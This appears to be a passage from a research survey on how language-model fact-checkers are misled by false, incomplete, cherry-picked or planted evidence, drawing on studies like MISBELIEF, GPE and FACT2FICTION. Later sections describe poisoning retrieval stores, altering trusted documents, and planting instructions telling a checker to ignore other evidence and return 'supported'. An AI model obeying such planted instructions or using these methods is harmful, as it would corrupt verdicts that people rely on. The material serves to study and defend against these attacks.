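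GPT-4o also accepted more false answers when the errors in the reference were more realistic. Under random swaps, it accepted between 14% and 43% of the false answers that matched the swapped reference, depending on the collection. Under plausible swaps, it accepted between 60% and 80%. Mistakes in real reference sets are more likely to resemble the plausible swaps, so GPT-4o's tendency to override a wrong reference offers less protection in practice than the random swaps suggest.

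A checker that could tell good evidence from bad would be better than one that always obeys or always overrides. Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, tested seven models for this ability. They first asked each model for verdicts without evidence. Where the model was right, they supplied false evidence and measured its *persistence rate*, the share of right verdicts it kept. Where it was wrong, they supplied accurate evidence and measured its *correction rate*, the share of wrong verdicts it put right. The two combine into a margin:

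margin = correction rate + persistence rate − 1

A checker that always follows its evidence has a correction rate of 1 and a persistence rate of 0, so its margin is 0. A checker that never changes its verdict has the opposite rates and also has a margin of 0. A positive margin means accurate evidence corrects the checker more often than false evidence misleads it.

The researchers also collected 3,995 true claims about events in 2024 and 2025 that happened after every model's training cutoff. The models got these claims wrong without evidence, and the researchers then gave them accurate evidence. The table shows percentages for four of the models. Its persistence and correction rates cover claims on which the model gave the same verdict in every run without evidence, a sign of confidence.

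| Model | Persistence against false evidence | Correction by accurate evidence | New events still wrong after accurate evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3 | 71.7 | 40.8 | 42.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.6 | 29.8 | 11.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 24.7 | 44.0 |
| Llama3-8B | 30.0 | 30.8 | 2.7 |

DeepSeek-v3 has the only positive margin of the four, 0.12, and Llama3-8B has the lowest, −0.39. The order reverses on new events, where Llama3-8B accepted nearly all of the true claims once it had the evidence, while DeepSeek-v3 still rejected 43% of them. The resistance that protected DeepSeek-v3 from false evidence may also have led it to reject accurate evidence about new events. But the new-event test contains only true claims, so a model that answers "supported" whenever it sees evidence would get a perfect score. Llama3-8B may have done well mainly because it tends to accept whatever evidence it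 is given.

Models that knew more were not always better at judging evidence. Without evidence, Qwen3-32B was right on 88% of claims and DeepSeek-v3 on 64%, but after false evidence both were right on about 45%. Within the Llama 3 family, though, the margin improved with size, reaching 0.50 for the 70-billion-parameter model. This doesn't contradict Lee and colleagues' finding on size, because they rewarded judges for following the reference even when it was wrong.

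As a possible remedy, Sun and colleagues also ran each model five times with the evidence and five times without it, then chose which verdict to use by comparing how much the answers varied in each set. When half of the evidence was false, this method was right 57% to 63% of the time across six models, compared with 50% for guessing. Models can apparently distinguish good evidence from bad to some extent, but not reliably.

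Ordinary accuracy tests do not show whether a checker follows the evidence or its own memory, because the two usually agree. In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this by repeatedly deleting the sentences a model had cited for its verdict and asking again. A checker that follows the evidence should eventually answer "not enough information". Standard models often kept their verdict and cited another sentence or none. For the claim that Queen is a British rock band formed in London, one model kept its verdict after the supporting sentence was deleted, and cited an unrelated one. Keeping the verdict may sometimes be legitimate, since the remaining sentences can also support the claim.

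Deng and colleagues then trained models on each claim twice, once with its evidence and the right verdict, and once without the evidence and with an instruction to abstain. After training, the models' verdicts depended more on the evidence. A developer of a groundedness checker should want this, but it also gives the caller more control over the verdict.

### Following the evidence and objecting to it

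A checker could also report the two judgements separately, stating that the brochure supports 1923 and adding that the year looks wrong. The caller would still get the verdict they asked for, and someone could look into the objection.

Some models already do something similar when they write answers. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) changed facts, mostly dates, in the passages models were given to answer from. They expected a model either to repeat the altered value or to give the original from memory. But in about a quarter of its records, Qwen2.5-14B gave the altered value, stated the one it remembered and objected to the source. Llama-3.1-8B did this in fewer than 1% of its records, Qwen2.5-7B did it once, and the three smaller Qwen models never did.

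These models were writing answers, so the result shows only that a checker could respond this way. Some objections would be false alarms about recent changes that the model had not learned. A caller could tolerate these more easily than wrong verdicts, because an objection does not by itself block a claim.

This information would be hard to recover afterwards from the answer and its citations. Abbas and colleagues found that entailment classifiers did no better than chance at telling whether an answer came from the passage or from memory. The model itself has to detect the conflict and report it.

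### Fabricated evidence that is hard to refute

In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested models on false evidence that is hard to recognize as false. Their benchmark, MISBELIEF, contains 4,800 false claims based on real news articles in eight fields, including health, sports and politics. The claims are split equally among three levels of difficulty. Easy claims contain obvious errors, medium ones mix true and false details, and hard ones subtly distort the article. GPT-4.1 wrote the claims and three pieces of supporting evidence for each, then revised the evidence to make it more credible.

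The models rated each claim from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust), first without evidence and then with it. Wan and colleagues call this rating a belief score. They tested GPT-5, GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama3-8B, two Qwen2.5 models, and Qwen-turbo with and without its reasoning mode. These are some of the average scores, with evidence from the third round of revision:

| Model | Easy claims, before → after | Hard claims, before → after |
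|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.19 → 2.86 | 1.94 → 3.91 |
| Llama3-8B | 1.19 → 2.51 | 2.00 → 3.39 |
| Qwen-turbo, reasoning | 1.28 → 3.00 | 2.03 → 4.05 |
| Qwen-turbo, no reasoning | 1.38 → 2.37 | 2.09 → 3.36 |

Across all models, scores rose by an average of 93%, and GPT-5's rose by 120%. The changes in points are easier to interpret, because the scale starts at 1 and a low starting score inflates the percentages. On hard claims, GPT-5 went from distrust to near full trust. A single piece of revised evidence raised its scores by 85%. The unrevised evidence slightly lowered its trust in hard claims, from 1.94 to 1.72.

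Reasoning made Qwen-turbo 23% more susceptible on average. Wan and colleagues suspect that reasoning models build on the premises they are given and prioritize coherence over their stored knowledge. The thinking Qwen model in the swapped-reference experiment may have followed its references for the same reason, though Lee and colleagues counted following them as a success. GPT-5 likewise had one of the best results in Lee and colleagues' paper and one of the larger shifts in Wan and colleagues' paper.

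The wording of the test may help explain this contrast. The question in the prompt is whether the model believes the claim "based on the provided evidence". A model could interpret this as asking whether the evidence supports the claim, in which case a high score would be correct. The scores therefore don't establish that the models came to believe the claims, but they do show what a checker with similar instructions would report to those relying on it.

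Wan and colleagues also tested whether the evidence affected GPT-5's advice. They wrote 800 everyday questions based on claims that GPT-5 had rejected without the evidence but accepted with it. The evidence changed the advice in 29% of these cases, sometimes from caution to a risky step. The figure would be lower for false claims in general, because the researchers had selected claims for which the evidence had already changed GPT-5's verdict.

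People also had trouble spotting the fabrications. Two misinformation specialists rated 200 pieces of the fabricated evidence without looking anything up, and judged 89.5% at least moderately credible. Consulting other sources is the obvious way to do better, but a checker that sees only what the caller supplies cannot do that.

As a defence, Wan and colleagues had another model describe the deceptive intent behind each piece of evidence, and placed that description before the evidence. This lowered the scores by 8% to 41%, depending on the models. Descriptions by GPT-4.1, which had also written the evidence, had the strongest effect. We can't tell from scores for false claims alone whether the defence is worth using, because a warning that made a model doubt everything would lower them too.

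### What a checker is able to contest

Whether a model resists a false statement depends on what it could use to refute it. Park, Choi and Nam (2026), in *Poisoned Playbooks*, based a classification, the *verification boundary*, on this idea. They studied AI agents that use public write-ups to analyse security weaknesses in software. They gave the agents write-ups containing false claims and recorded whether the agents' plans came to depend on those claims. The classification depends on the materials the agent can inspect (S) and its parametric knowledge (K).

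| What could refute the claim | How often agents adopted it |
|---|---|
| The materials at hand, S | Almost never |
| Not S, but the model's own knowledge, K | Depended on the model |
| Neither S nor K | Almost always |

The same classes apply to checkers of text. Suppose a forged note gives the insurer's flood excess as £250, but the policy passage beside it gives £500. The checker can find that contradiction in its evidence. The misprinted brochure contains no such contradiction, but a model can detect the error if it learned the bridge's opening date in training. If the software supplies only last year's policy, which was accurate when written, the checker can't tell from the passages or its training that the terms have changed.

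A strict checker, which ignores its own knowledge, can contest a false statement only when the supplied evidence contradicts it. A checker that uses its own knowledge can also object to the brochure, but it will sometimes reject accurate news. The choice between the two makes no difference for last year's policy, because the model knows nothing that contradicts it. Many of the hard MISBELIEF claims probably resemble the policy, since only the original article would reveal the distortion.

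A better model can refute more claims from its own knowledge. Park and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 rejected some claims that the older Opus 4 had accepted. Other claims misled both models because they concerned the behaviour of outside software that the agents could not observe. More reasoning does not supply a missing fact, but an agent with tools to test the software might find it.

The near-universal adoption in the last class partly reflects how Park and colleagues defined the classes. For the real-world cases, they assigned classes using both the available evidence and the agents' observed behaviour, so a claim that an agent had rejected would have been less likely to end up in the class of claims it could not refute. The classification explains the results well, but assigning the classes before running the agents would make it a stronger predictor.

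When Park and colleagues told agents to separate what they could verify from what a write-up merely asserted, the agents went back to the materials at hand and rejected nearly all the false claims in the cases tested. Comparing several sources also made agents less likely to accept false claims, provided one of the sources was correct. If an agent has neither materials to check a claim against nor a correct source for comparison, Park and colleagues recommend that it seek more evidence or leave the decision to a person. A checker in that position could still return "supported", but it should add that it had nothing that could have shown the evidence to be wrong.

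## Evidence that is true but incomplete

Suppose a user asks an AI research assistant how many documents in an archive date from 1920. The assistant runs a search tool, which prints "Found 20 document(s)" and lists them, and then tells the user that the archive holds exactly 20 such documents. The real number is 4,772, but the tool fetches at most 20 and its output doesn't mention the limit. A checker that compares the answer with the tool's output will probably approve it. Unlike the misprinted brochure, the output contains nothing false for the checker to contest.

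In *Who Verifies the Tools?*, Jeffries (2026) found this fault in a working system that the Pilsudski Institute in New York uses to search 17,807 historical documents. The fault was in the formatter, the code that turns a tool's result into text for a model to read. The search worked as its programmers intended. For 90 different years, the archive held more matches than one search could return.

### What changes when the tool states its limits

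Jeffries found four kinds of omission in the system's output and took ten real tool results for each. Each result had two versions, one with the omission and one that repaired it. For the archive search, the repaired version began "Showing the first 20 of 4772 documents". Three models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro) then answered users' questions using one version or the other. In a separate test, Jeffries wrote one false answer for each result and asked three checkers whether the tool's output supported it. The answer was the same for both versions, so only the wording of the output could change the verdict.

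| What the output left out | Agents' answers with a false or unfounded claim, before → after repair | Checkers' acceptances of the false answer, before → after repair |
|---|---|---|
| How much text the tool had searched | 100% → 8% | 30 of 30 → 0 of 30 |
| How many results it had cut off | 62% → 0% | 30 of 30 → 0 of 30 |
| That a page number was an estimate | 100% → 20% | 30 of 30 → 0 of 30 |
| Which numbering system an identifier came from | 100% → 94% | 18 of 30 → 14 of 30 |

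In the first three rows, all 90 verdicts flipped from acceptance to rejection. The checkers could evidently read the evidence but lacked a sentence about its limits. Some versions of the repaired wording also gave instructions, such as not to tell the user that a word was absent from a document, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the instructions from that of the disclosed facts. Jeffries also built the cases from known faults, so the percentages don't show how often such faults occur.

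The checkers arguably should have rejected some of the false answers anyway. A pedantic reader would have noticed that "Found 20 document(s)" doesn't rule out others in the archive. But one tool printed "Searched the FULL text" after scanning only the first million characters of a longer transcript. That statement is false, not just incomplete, and careful reading would not have exposed it.

A further test varied the checker's question as well as its evidence. Jeffries took 46 false answers that agents had written about search limits and totals, and had two checkers judge each one in four conditions. These are the acceptance rates:

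| Question put to the checker | Tool output only | Tool output plus the missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer supported? | 96% | 61% |
| Is the answer correct? | 98% | 0% |

Asking about correctness did not help a checker that had only the tool's output. Adding the missing facts helped only partly while the question was still about support, perhaps because "supported" can reasonably be read as "supported by the tool's output". The checkers rejected every false answer only when they had the facts and a question that made those facts relevant. In the earlier test, the support question had been enough, but there the missing details were in the tool's output itself. A developer who adds such details as a separate note should therefore check that the prompt tells the checker to use them.

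Identifiers were the exception. The archive numbers its documents and page scans separately, and all but two of the document numbers are also valid numbers for unrelated scans. In the test, a user wanted a scan number, but the output contained only a document number. Agents should have reported that the output gave no scan number, but they did so in just 7 of 120 answers, even when the output supplied the missing information by labelling the number as a document's. Jeffries recommends that the software itself reject a number of the wrong type.

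The other omissions are easy to repair once someone has found them. Jeffries wrote a short prompt for having a coding agent compare what each tool does with what the model can learn from its output. In the archive's system, the agents found the two faults that were still present and twelve that Jeffries had not listed. They also found faults in two popular open-source agent systems, OpenClaw and Hermes. In Hermes, a file search cut long lines at 500 characters without marking the cut. Such an audit requires the tool's source code, which a checker doesn't normally see.

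### Choosing the evidence on purpose

The archive tool hid 4,752 documents by accident, but a caller who wants a false claim to pass can leave out evidence deliberately. Often some of the evidence will support the claim by chance, and the caller can show the checker only that part.

The maker of a worthless sleeping pill could run twenty independent tests of it, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance of at least one positive result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. With sixty tests, it rises to 95%. The maker could then give the checker one positive report and withhold the others. The report would be authentic, its figures would be accurate, and it would support the claim that the pill works.

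A positive report's value as evidence depends almost entirely on the reports that the checker doesn't see. Suppose that half of all such pills work, and that the test comes out positive for 80% of working pills and 5% of worthless ones. If the maker ran one test and it was positive, the odds that the pill works are 0.80 to 0.05, or 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. If the maker ran twenty tests and would have shown a positive result from any of them, a working pill would almost certainly have produced at least one positive, but a worthless one would have done so 64% of the time. The odds that the pill works are then only about 1.6 to 1, a probability of 61%. A reader who saw all twenty reports, nineteen of them negative, could be practically certain that the pill doesn't work.

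The checker receives the same page in the first two cases, and even a perfect reader would accept the claim in both. A better model would help only if it requested the number of tests the maker had run and the maker answered honestly.

### When silence gives a seller away

Economists have studied a similar problem since around 1980, in which a seller knows more than a buyer about a product and may stay silent but may not lie. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, used the example of boxes of apples to show why sellers of poor goods may not be able to pass them off as average by saying nothing.

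A box can hold anything from 0 to 100 apples, and buyers know that the seller has counted them. Suppose the label reads "at least six apples". If the box held seven, the seller could truthfully have written "at least seven" and charged more, so buyers conclude that it holds exactly six. By the same reasoning, they conclude that a box with no label is empty. Because buyers assume the box holds the fewest apples the label allows, the seller does best to state the true number. Economists call this *unravelling*, because sellers with the fullest boxes disclose first, then those with the next fullest, until only sellers with empty boxes have any reason not to disclose.

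Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who can report or conceal each of his N pieces of data about a product. In equilibrium (when neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone), the salesman conceals nothing that matters to the purchase. Milgrom acknowledged that this assumes the buyer can verify a statement such as "I have reported everything I know", and so can tell when the salesman is hiding something.

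That assumption often fails. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, examined why company managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price but not the earnings. As *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) summarises the model, a manager may have no evidence and cannot prove the lack of it, so a manager with bad news can pretend to have no news. In the same paper's example from finance, investors don't know how long a trader has been testing a strategy in private, so the trader can present a shorter record in place of a longer one with more bad results.

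The effect is easy to calculate for the apples. Suppose every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely, and buyers pay for the number of apples they expect. A share u of sellers haven't counted their apples and can't prove it. Sellers who have counted will label a box only if it holds more than t apples, where t is the average number in an unlabelled box. Unlabelled boxes come either from sellers who don't know, with 50 apples on average, or from sellers who know and have fewer than t. Solving for t gives

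t = 100·√u / (1 + √u)

| Share of sellers who haven't counted (u) | Sellers who have counted stay silent below |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 apples |
| 1% | 9 apples |
| 10% | 24 apples |
| 50% | 41 apples |

Even a few sellers who honestly don't know how many apples they have make it much easier for others to hide a low count. When only one seller in a hundred hasn't counted, a seller with two apples can sell them for the price of nine. The sellers who haven't counted lose money, because their boxes hold 50 apples on average but sell for the price of 41 when half of all sellers haven't counted, and for the price of nine when almost all have.

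*Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) lists several other reasons why unravelling can fail, including the cost of disclosure and facts that a seller can prove only in part. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) points out that the cost must outweigh what the seller would gain by disclosing. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) gives a condition that is more relevant to checkers. Full disclosure requires a buyer who responds to every small improvement in the evidence, for instance by paying a little more.

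Suppose instead that the price is fixed, and that the buyer will take a box if they expect it to hold at least 60 apples. Every seller with 20 or more apples can truthfully write "at least 20". Those boxes average 60, so the buyer takes them all, and a box of 25 sells as easily as a box of 95. The seller with 95 apples gains nothing by giving the exact number, so a vague label doesn't reveal that a box holds only 25.

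### A checker as the buyer

Unlike these buyers, the usual checker draws no conclusion from what the caller didn't send. Dye's buyer can't tell whether a particular seller is hiding something, but values every unlabelled box less. A checker given the sleeping-pill report would return the same score whether the maker had run one test or twenty.

A tick also resembles the sale at a fixed price, because the caller gains nothing by sending more evidence once a claim has passed the threshold. The relying party therefore can't infer much when a caller sends little evidence, since even honest callers with strong cases have no reason to send more.

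Limits on how much evidence a checker can take in make the problem worse. In a variant of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only k of the N pieces of data, and the salesman reports the k most favourable. Checkers have similar limits. Google's service, for example, accepts at most 200 "facts". Milgrom's buyer allows for the selection by assuming that each unreported item is no better than the worst reported one. A checker could do the same only if it knew N and knew that the caller had an interest in the verdict.

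Many callers send a single passage because only one exists. A checker that marked them all down for possible omissions would reject many true claims, like those of the honest sellers in the apple example. Suspicion of omissions works best when the checker knows what should be there. If the insurer's policy has a contents page listing twelve sections and the software supplies eleven, the checker can request the twelfth. From the line "Showing the first 20 of 4772 documents", the checker can also tell how much is missing, which moves it from Dye's situation towards Grossman's. If the caller might lie about the total, the total would have to come from another source, such as a proof that a search was run in full or an opponent who supplies what the caller omitted.

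### Truthful posts and unsupported rumours

Omitted evidence causes trouble, and readers add to it by filling the gaps themselves. Hu, He and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, using 1,090 rumours that circulated on Twitter during six events, including the *Charlie Hebdo* attack and the Germanwings crash. For each rumour, they used language models to assemble a feed of posts that matched the source records but did not establish the rumour. Without knowing the rumour, the model being tested read the feed and reported its conclusions. It then judged whether the feed supported the rumour. The researchers repeated this five times for each rumour with each of fourteen models.

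Twelve of the fourteen models accepted the rumours in more than 65% of runs. In the *Charlie Hebdo* case, posts reported that a police officer, Ahmed Merabet, was present near the start of the attack and later died. A model concluded that he was the first victim, though no post gave the order of the deaths. In the case of the Sydney café siege, a post mentioned 13 people, and a model took this to be the number of hostages.

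These errors differ from the one about the sleeping pill, where the missing reports would have changed what the evidence showed and nothing on the page hinted at them. In this case, a careful reader could have seen from the feed alone that the order of the deaths was unknown, and should have answered that the feed didn't support the claim. A better checker could therefore make fewer of these errors with the same evidence. The models that Hu and colleagues tested were mostly small or old by the standards of late 2026, with GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 among the newest, so current models may well be harder to mislead. The acceptance rates also aren't rates of false acceptance, because some of the rumours were unverified rather than false.

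Adding reviewers helped little. When five runs voted, the majority still accepted between 60% and 75% of the rumours, depending on the group of models. A separate judge that read the feed and all five reports accepted between 58% and 70%. All five reports were based on the same posts, so their agreement added no evidence. Step-by-step reasoning made results worse for the two small models tested with it.

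Hu and colleagues then looked for a way to detect such feeds. They measured how strongly each post, shown alone, moved a model towards the rumour, and deleted the strongest one. This reversed the model's acceptance in 15.5% of feeds, compared with 4.8% when they deleted another post at random. But strong influence is a poor warning sign, since decisive evidence ought to be influential too. In artificial worlds where the researchers knew all the facts, models responded similarly to feeds that misled and feeds that proved their claims.

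A monitor called Grounded Monitor examines how well posts support a claim instead of how much influence they have. A language model labels each post by its relation to the claim. For example, posts about delayed flights and stranded passengers make it plausible that an airport has closed, but only something like an official closure notice establishes it. If the feed strongly promotes the claim but no single post establishes it, the monitor issues a warning. The model then judges the same feed again, with "uncertain" as a permitted answer.

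The researchers tested four models on 158 rumours and 80 claims that were not rumours. A decision counted as correct if the model accepted a non-rumour or did not accept a rumour. The monitor raised accuracy by 11.2 to 29.0 percentage points with the original names, and by 5.6 to 13.7 points when the researchers gave the people and places fictional names and generated new feeds.

The gains are less impressive when compared with a model that never accepts a claim. Such a model would be right on all 158 rumours and wrong on the other 80 claims, an accuracy of 66%. With the monitor, the four models reached between 68% and 77% on the renamed feeds, and each scored lower on the original feeds. Part of the improvement probably comes from the new option to answer "uncertain", which the experiment didn't test separately from the warning.

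The monitor also looks for support in one post at a time, so it finds none for a claim that can be established only by combining several posts, like the earlier one about Acme's founder. It found a supporting post for only 39% of the non-rumours, compared with 6% of the rumours. Hu and colleagues suggest treating "uncertain" as a request for human review, which seems sensible given this weakness.

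### Looking for selection afterwards

When a checker can't see what a caller left out, an auditor might still find signs of selection in what the caller chose to show. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) tried this in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, with little success. A counterfactual explanation tells someone what would have changed an automated decision. In the paper's example, a lender tells a rejected applicant, Alice, that she would have got the loan with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. This is true, but she would also have got the loan if she had been a man, which the lender chooses not to tell her.

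The lender had said it preferred explanations that change as few features as possible. By that rule, the explanation about gender should have come first, because it changes one feature and the other changes two. Hinns and colleagues call an explanation cherry-picked if it isn't the top-ranked one under the rule the provider is supposed to follow. To apply this definition, an auditor has to know the rule and all the explanations the provider could have produced.

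The researchers compared three levels of access. With the full code, the settings and a precise rule, the auditor can re-run the procedure and may catch the provider breaking the rule. In one test, the rule was to choose the smallest overall change, and the auditor noticed that some reported explanations weren't the best available. When the rule was only to change few features, many explanations tied, and the auditor found no violations in the first ten cases but eight in a check of 100.

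An auditor who lacks some of the settings has a harder task, because the methods that generate explanations involve chance. Hinns and colleagues ran one popular method many times on census data with different random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices). Half of the runs could change any feature, and the other half avoided sensitive ones such as sex and marital status, as a provider with something to hide might. In 25 of 100 paired comparisons, the restricted run needed fewer changes than the unrestricted one, even though it had fewer features to choose from. This can happen because the method stops at the first explanation that works and doesn't look for the best. A cherry-picked set of explanations can therefore look better than an honest one, and an auditor who has only the explanations can hardly ever tell that they were cherry-picked.

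An auditor can prove cherry-picking by finding one better explanation that the provider withheld, but to rule it out, the auditor would have to examine every explanation the provider might have produced. Re-running the stated procedure can't rule it out either, because a match shows only that the explanation could have come from that procedure, not that the provider tried no others. A provider can also look at all the explanations before deciding which ranking rule to announce.

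The study covers one kind of evidence, and its experiments use simple models and a single standard dataset, but the same reasoning applies to the sleeping pill. An auditor could repeat the analysis in the maker's one positive report, get the same figures, and learn nothing about the other nineteen tests. Hinns and colleagues recommend settling the procedure beforehand, for example by requiring providers to declare their random seeds or to report results across a fixed set of them. For the pill, the maker would announce each test before running it, so that an auditor could count the missing reports.

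### The fact that settles the question

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Verification Mirage* that giving a checker more true information is not enough by itself. They studied models that answer questions about medical images and then check their own answers. Across six models and five datasets, the checkers accepted 71% of the wrong answers.

To find out what kind of evidence would help, the researchers took 40 medical images, each with a box marked around one region in the dataset's annotations. The questions were simple, such as whether the centre of the box was in the left or right half of the image. Five models judged one right and one wrong answer to each question in three conditions. They received no extra fact, the coordinate that settled the question, or the other coordinate, which was equally accurate but useless. For a left-or-right question, the useless coordinate was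 the box's vertical position.

| Extra fact supplied | Correct verdicts out of 400 attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 48.25% |
| True but irrelevant coordinate | 44.25% |
| Coordinate that settles the question | 57.25% |

The relevant coordinate raised the success rate by 9 points compared with no extra fact and by 13 compared with the irrelevant coordinate. The small drop with the irrelevant coordinate may mean little, because the models gave fewer usable verdicts in that condition and the lack of one counted as a failure. The researchers chose this measure after noticing such differences, but the relevant coordinate still had an advantage under the least favourable assumption about the missing verdicts.

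The models still failed in 43% of attempts when they had the fact that settled the question. A box's horizontal position is enough to tell whether it lies left or right of centre, so the models failed because they misread the evidence. Such errors limit how much complete evidence can improve a weak checker's verdicts.

Jin and colleagues built a checking method on the same idea. After a model accepts an answer, it solves the problem again without seeing that answer, then turns any disagreement between the two answers into one narrow question about the image. A fresh run of the model answers that question without seeing either answer, and the acceptance stands only if the new observation supports it. On average in the paper's main results, this cut the acceptance of wrong answers from 73% to 40%. Acceptance of right answers also fell, from about 84% to 62% when calculated from the same averages,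 so much of the improvement came from rejecting more answers, both right and wrong. Balanced accuracy rose from 55.5% to 61.2%, where guessing scores 50%.

A document checker could work in a similar way. Before giving a verdict on the sleeping pill, it would consider which fact would distinguish a pill that works from one that passed a test by chance, and then ask how many tests were run. A medical-image model can find its answer by looking at the picture again, but a document checker usually has to ask the caller, who can reply that there was only one test. Like Dye's buyer, the checker then can't tell whether the caller is withholding anything.

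## False and planted evidence, and how far combining sources helps

A caller who selects from true documents can only support claims that some of them happen to back, but someone who can get false text in front of the checker can supply evidence for any claim. Most researchers call this poisoning. False text can reach a checker in several ways, which differ in who has to be fooled and what could expose the falsehood.

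### How false text gets in

The caller can hand it over, as when the insurer's software sends only a policy passage in which someone has changed the flood excess from £500 to £250. (The fabricated evidence in MISBELIEF reached the models this way.)

An outsider can plant a document where the checker's search will find it, even when the caller is honest. The planted page has to compete with genuine pages for a place among the few passages the judge reads, and the genuine pages may contradict it.

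Someone can also alter the key facts in a real document. The altered version keeps the style and name of a trusted source, and it may have replaced the original.

Finally, a document can contain an instruction to the checker, such as an order to ignore the other documents and return "supported". A perfect reader would disregard the instruction because it is not evidence for the claim. Language models sometimes obey it because they receive evidence and real instructions in the same stream of text.

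Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026) survey these kinds of attacks in *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*. They also cover claims worded to misdirect the checker's search, which requires no false document.

### Replacing one, two or three documents

In *GPE*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared different kinds of false evidence on the same 638 claims. The claims concern politics, celebrities, science, medicine, history and everyday life, and come from fact-checking sites, news outlets and official bodies. Human annotators labelled each claim true, mostly true, half true, mostly false, false or uncertain. In each test, the researchers gave a checking method a claim and three documents, having replaced none, one, two or all of the documents with false ones.

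The false documents came in four kinds: persuasive passages written for language models, documents like those attackers plant in search collections, real documents with altered facts, and instructions posing as official documents. The researchers ran four checking methods on two models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4. Direct prompts the model for a single judgement. RAFTS builds arguments for and against the claim before judging it, SAFE splits the claim into facts and checks each one, and STEEL assesses the evidence in several stages. The table shows the percentage of correct labels for two of the four kinds of false document.

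| Model and method | None replaced | Instructions: 1 | 2 | 3 | Altered facts: 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Direct | 52.7 | 47.5 | 37.8 | 1.9 | 39.2 | 30.4 | 8.8 |
| DeepSeek, RAFTS | 49.8 | 49.4 | 47.0 | 21.9 | 31.5 | 26.5 | 12.2 |
| DeepSeek, SAFE | 46.2 | 39.5 | 35.4 | 2.0 | 27.1 | 16.6 | 5.6 |
| DeepSeek, STEEL | 52.5 | 52.5 | 49.2 | 29.2 | 30.6 | 22.7 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5.4, Direct | 50.2 | 40.9 | 7.5 | 1.9 | 38.7 | 33.2 | 18.2 |
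| GPT-5.4, RAFTS | 51.7 | 22.3 | 17.1 | 14.6 | 9.2 | 7.1 | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.4, SAFE | 49.2 | 27.1 | 13.2 | 2.8 | 16.8 | 11.0 | 4.4 |
| GPT-5.4, STEEL | 53.9 | 52.5 | 53.3 | 42.8 | 32.9 | 17.1 | 6.3 |

Even with three honest documents, no method labelled more than 54% of the claims correctly. Many of the errors were near misses, such as "mostly true" for "true". On a scale that gives partial credit for these, the methods scored between 77 and 85 out of 100. The methods also saw only three documents per claim, while the annotators could consult all the evidence collected for it.

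Altered real documents lowered accuracy the most. When they replaced all three originals, average accuracy across methods and models fell to 9.2%, compared with 11.6% for the persuasive passages, 12.2% for the planted-style documents and 14.6% for the instructions. Random guessing among the six labels would be right about 17% of the time, so the false evidence was steering the models away from the right label.

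Wang and colleagues give three reasons why some verdicts are still correct when every document is false. The model may have learned the answer in training, it may reject an incoherent passage, or the attack may have left part of the claim's evidence intact. The first reason probably matters most for STEEL on GPT-5.4, which still labelled 43% of claims correctly when it was given only instructions to mislabel them.

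STEEL resisted planted instructions well on both models as long as one honest document remained. Wang and colleagues credit its stages, which can pick out text that looks like an instruction and keep the raw documents away from the final decision. STEEL did no better than the simpler methods against altered facts, probably because a changed date is harder to spot in a news report than an order to ignore other evidence.

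Altering one of three documents cut RAFTS's score on GPT-5.4 from 51.7% to 9.2%. Its partial-credit score fell much less, from 82.5 to 61.4, which suggests that it mostly shifted to the middle labels instead of reversing its verdicts. RAFTS argues both sides, and one conflicting document gives it material for each. Splitting claims into facts didn't protect SAFE either, because it checked each fact against the same contaminated documents. With unaltered evidence on DeepSeek, SAFE also used about four times as much text per correct label as Direct.

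The researchers ran each configuration once, so small differences between methods may be due to chance. The declines under altered facts are far too large to be explained that way.

### Fact-checkers that publish their reasoning

In those tests, the false documents went straight to the checker. An outside attacker has to get them retrieved first. In *FACT2FICTION*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) tested such an attack on DEFAME and InFact, two automated fact-checkers that break a claim into smaller questions and search for evidence on each. Both systems publish a justification with every verdict. The researchers used the justifications to find the points a verdict depended on, then targeted those points with false evidence.

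The researchers tested each system only on claims it had already judged correctly, 269 for DEFAME and 274 for InFact. Each claim had its own store of about 820 pieces of evidence. Adding false documents equal to 1% of the store, or about eight documents, flipped 42% of DEFAME's verdicts and 46% of InFact's from "supported" to "refuted" or the reverse. An earlier attack that ignores the justifications and targets the claim as a whole flipped 34% and 36%. When the added documents equaled 8% of the store, the new attack flipped 64% and 60%.

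Eight false documents in a collection of 820 made up 65% of the evidence that DEFAME retrieved and 25% of what InFact retrieved. Both systems searched for the texts most similar in meaning to the query, without regard to who had published them. The share of false documents in a collection is therefore a poor guide to their share of the evidence the judge receives.

The justifications helped the attack most when it could plant only a few documents. At 1%, spreading the false evidence evenly over all the points, instead of concentrating it on the important ones, lowered the success rate by 8 percentage points for DEFAME and 12 for InFact. At 8%, it lowered the rate by only 4 and 3 percentage points. Writing the false evidence without reference to the justification lowered the rate by between 1.5 and 7 percentage points at these two levels. Each variant dropped only one use of the justification,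 so dropping both could have a larger effect.

He et al. conclude that fact-checkers face a trade-off between transparency and security. But withholding justifications looks like a poor defence, because the earlier attack flipped about a third of the verdicts without using them, and readers would lose their best way to spot a bad verdict.

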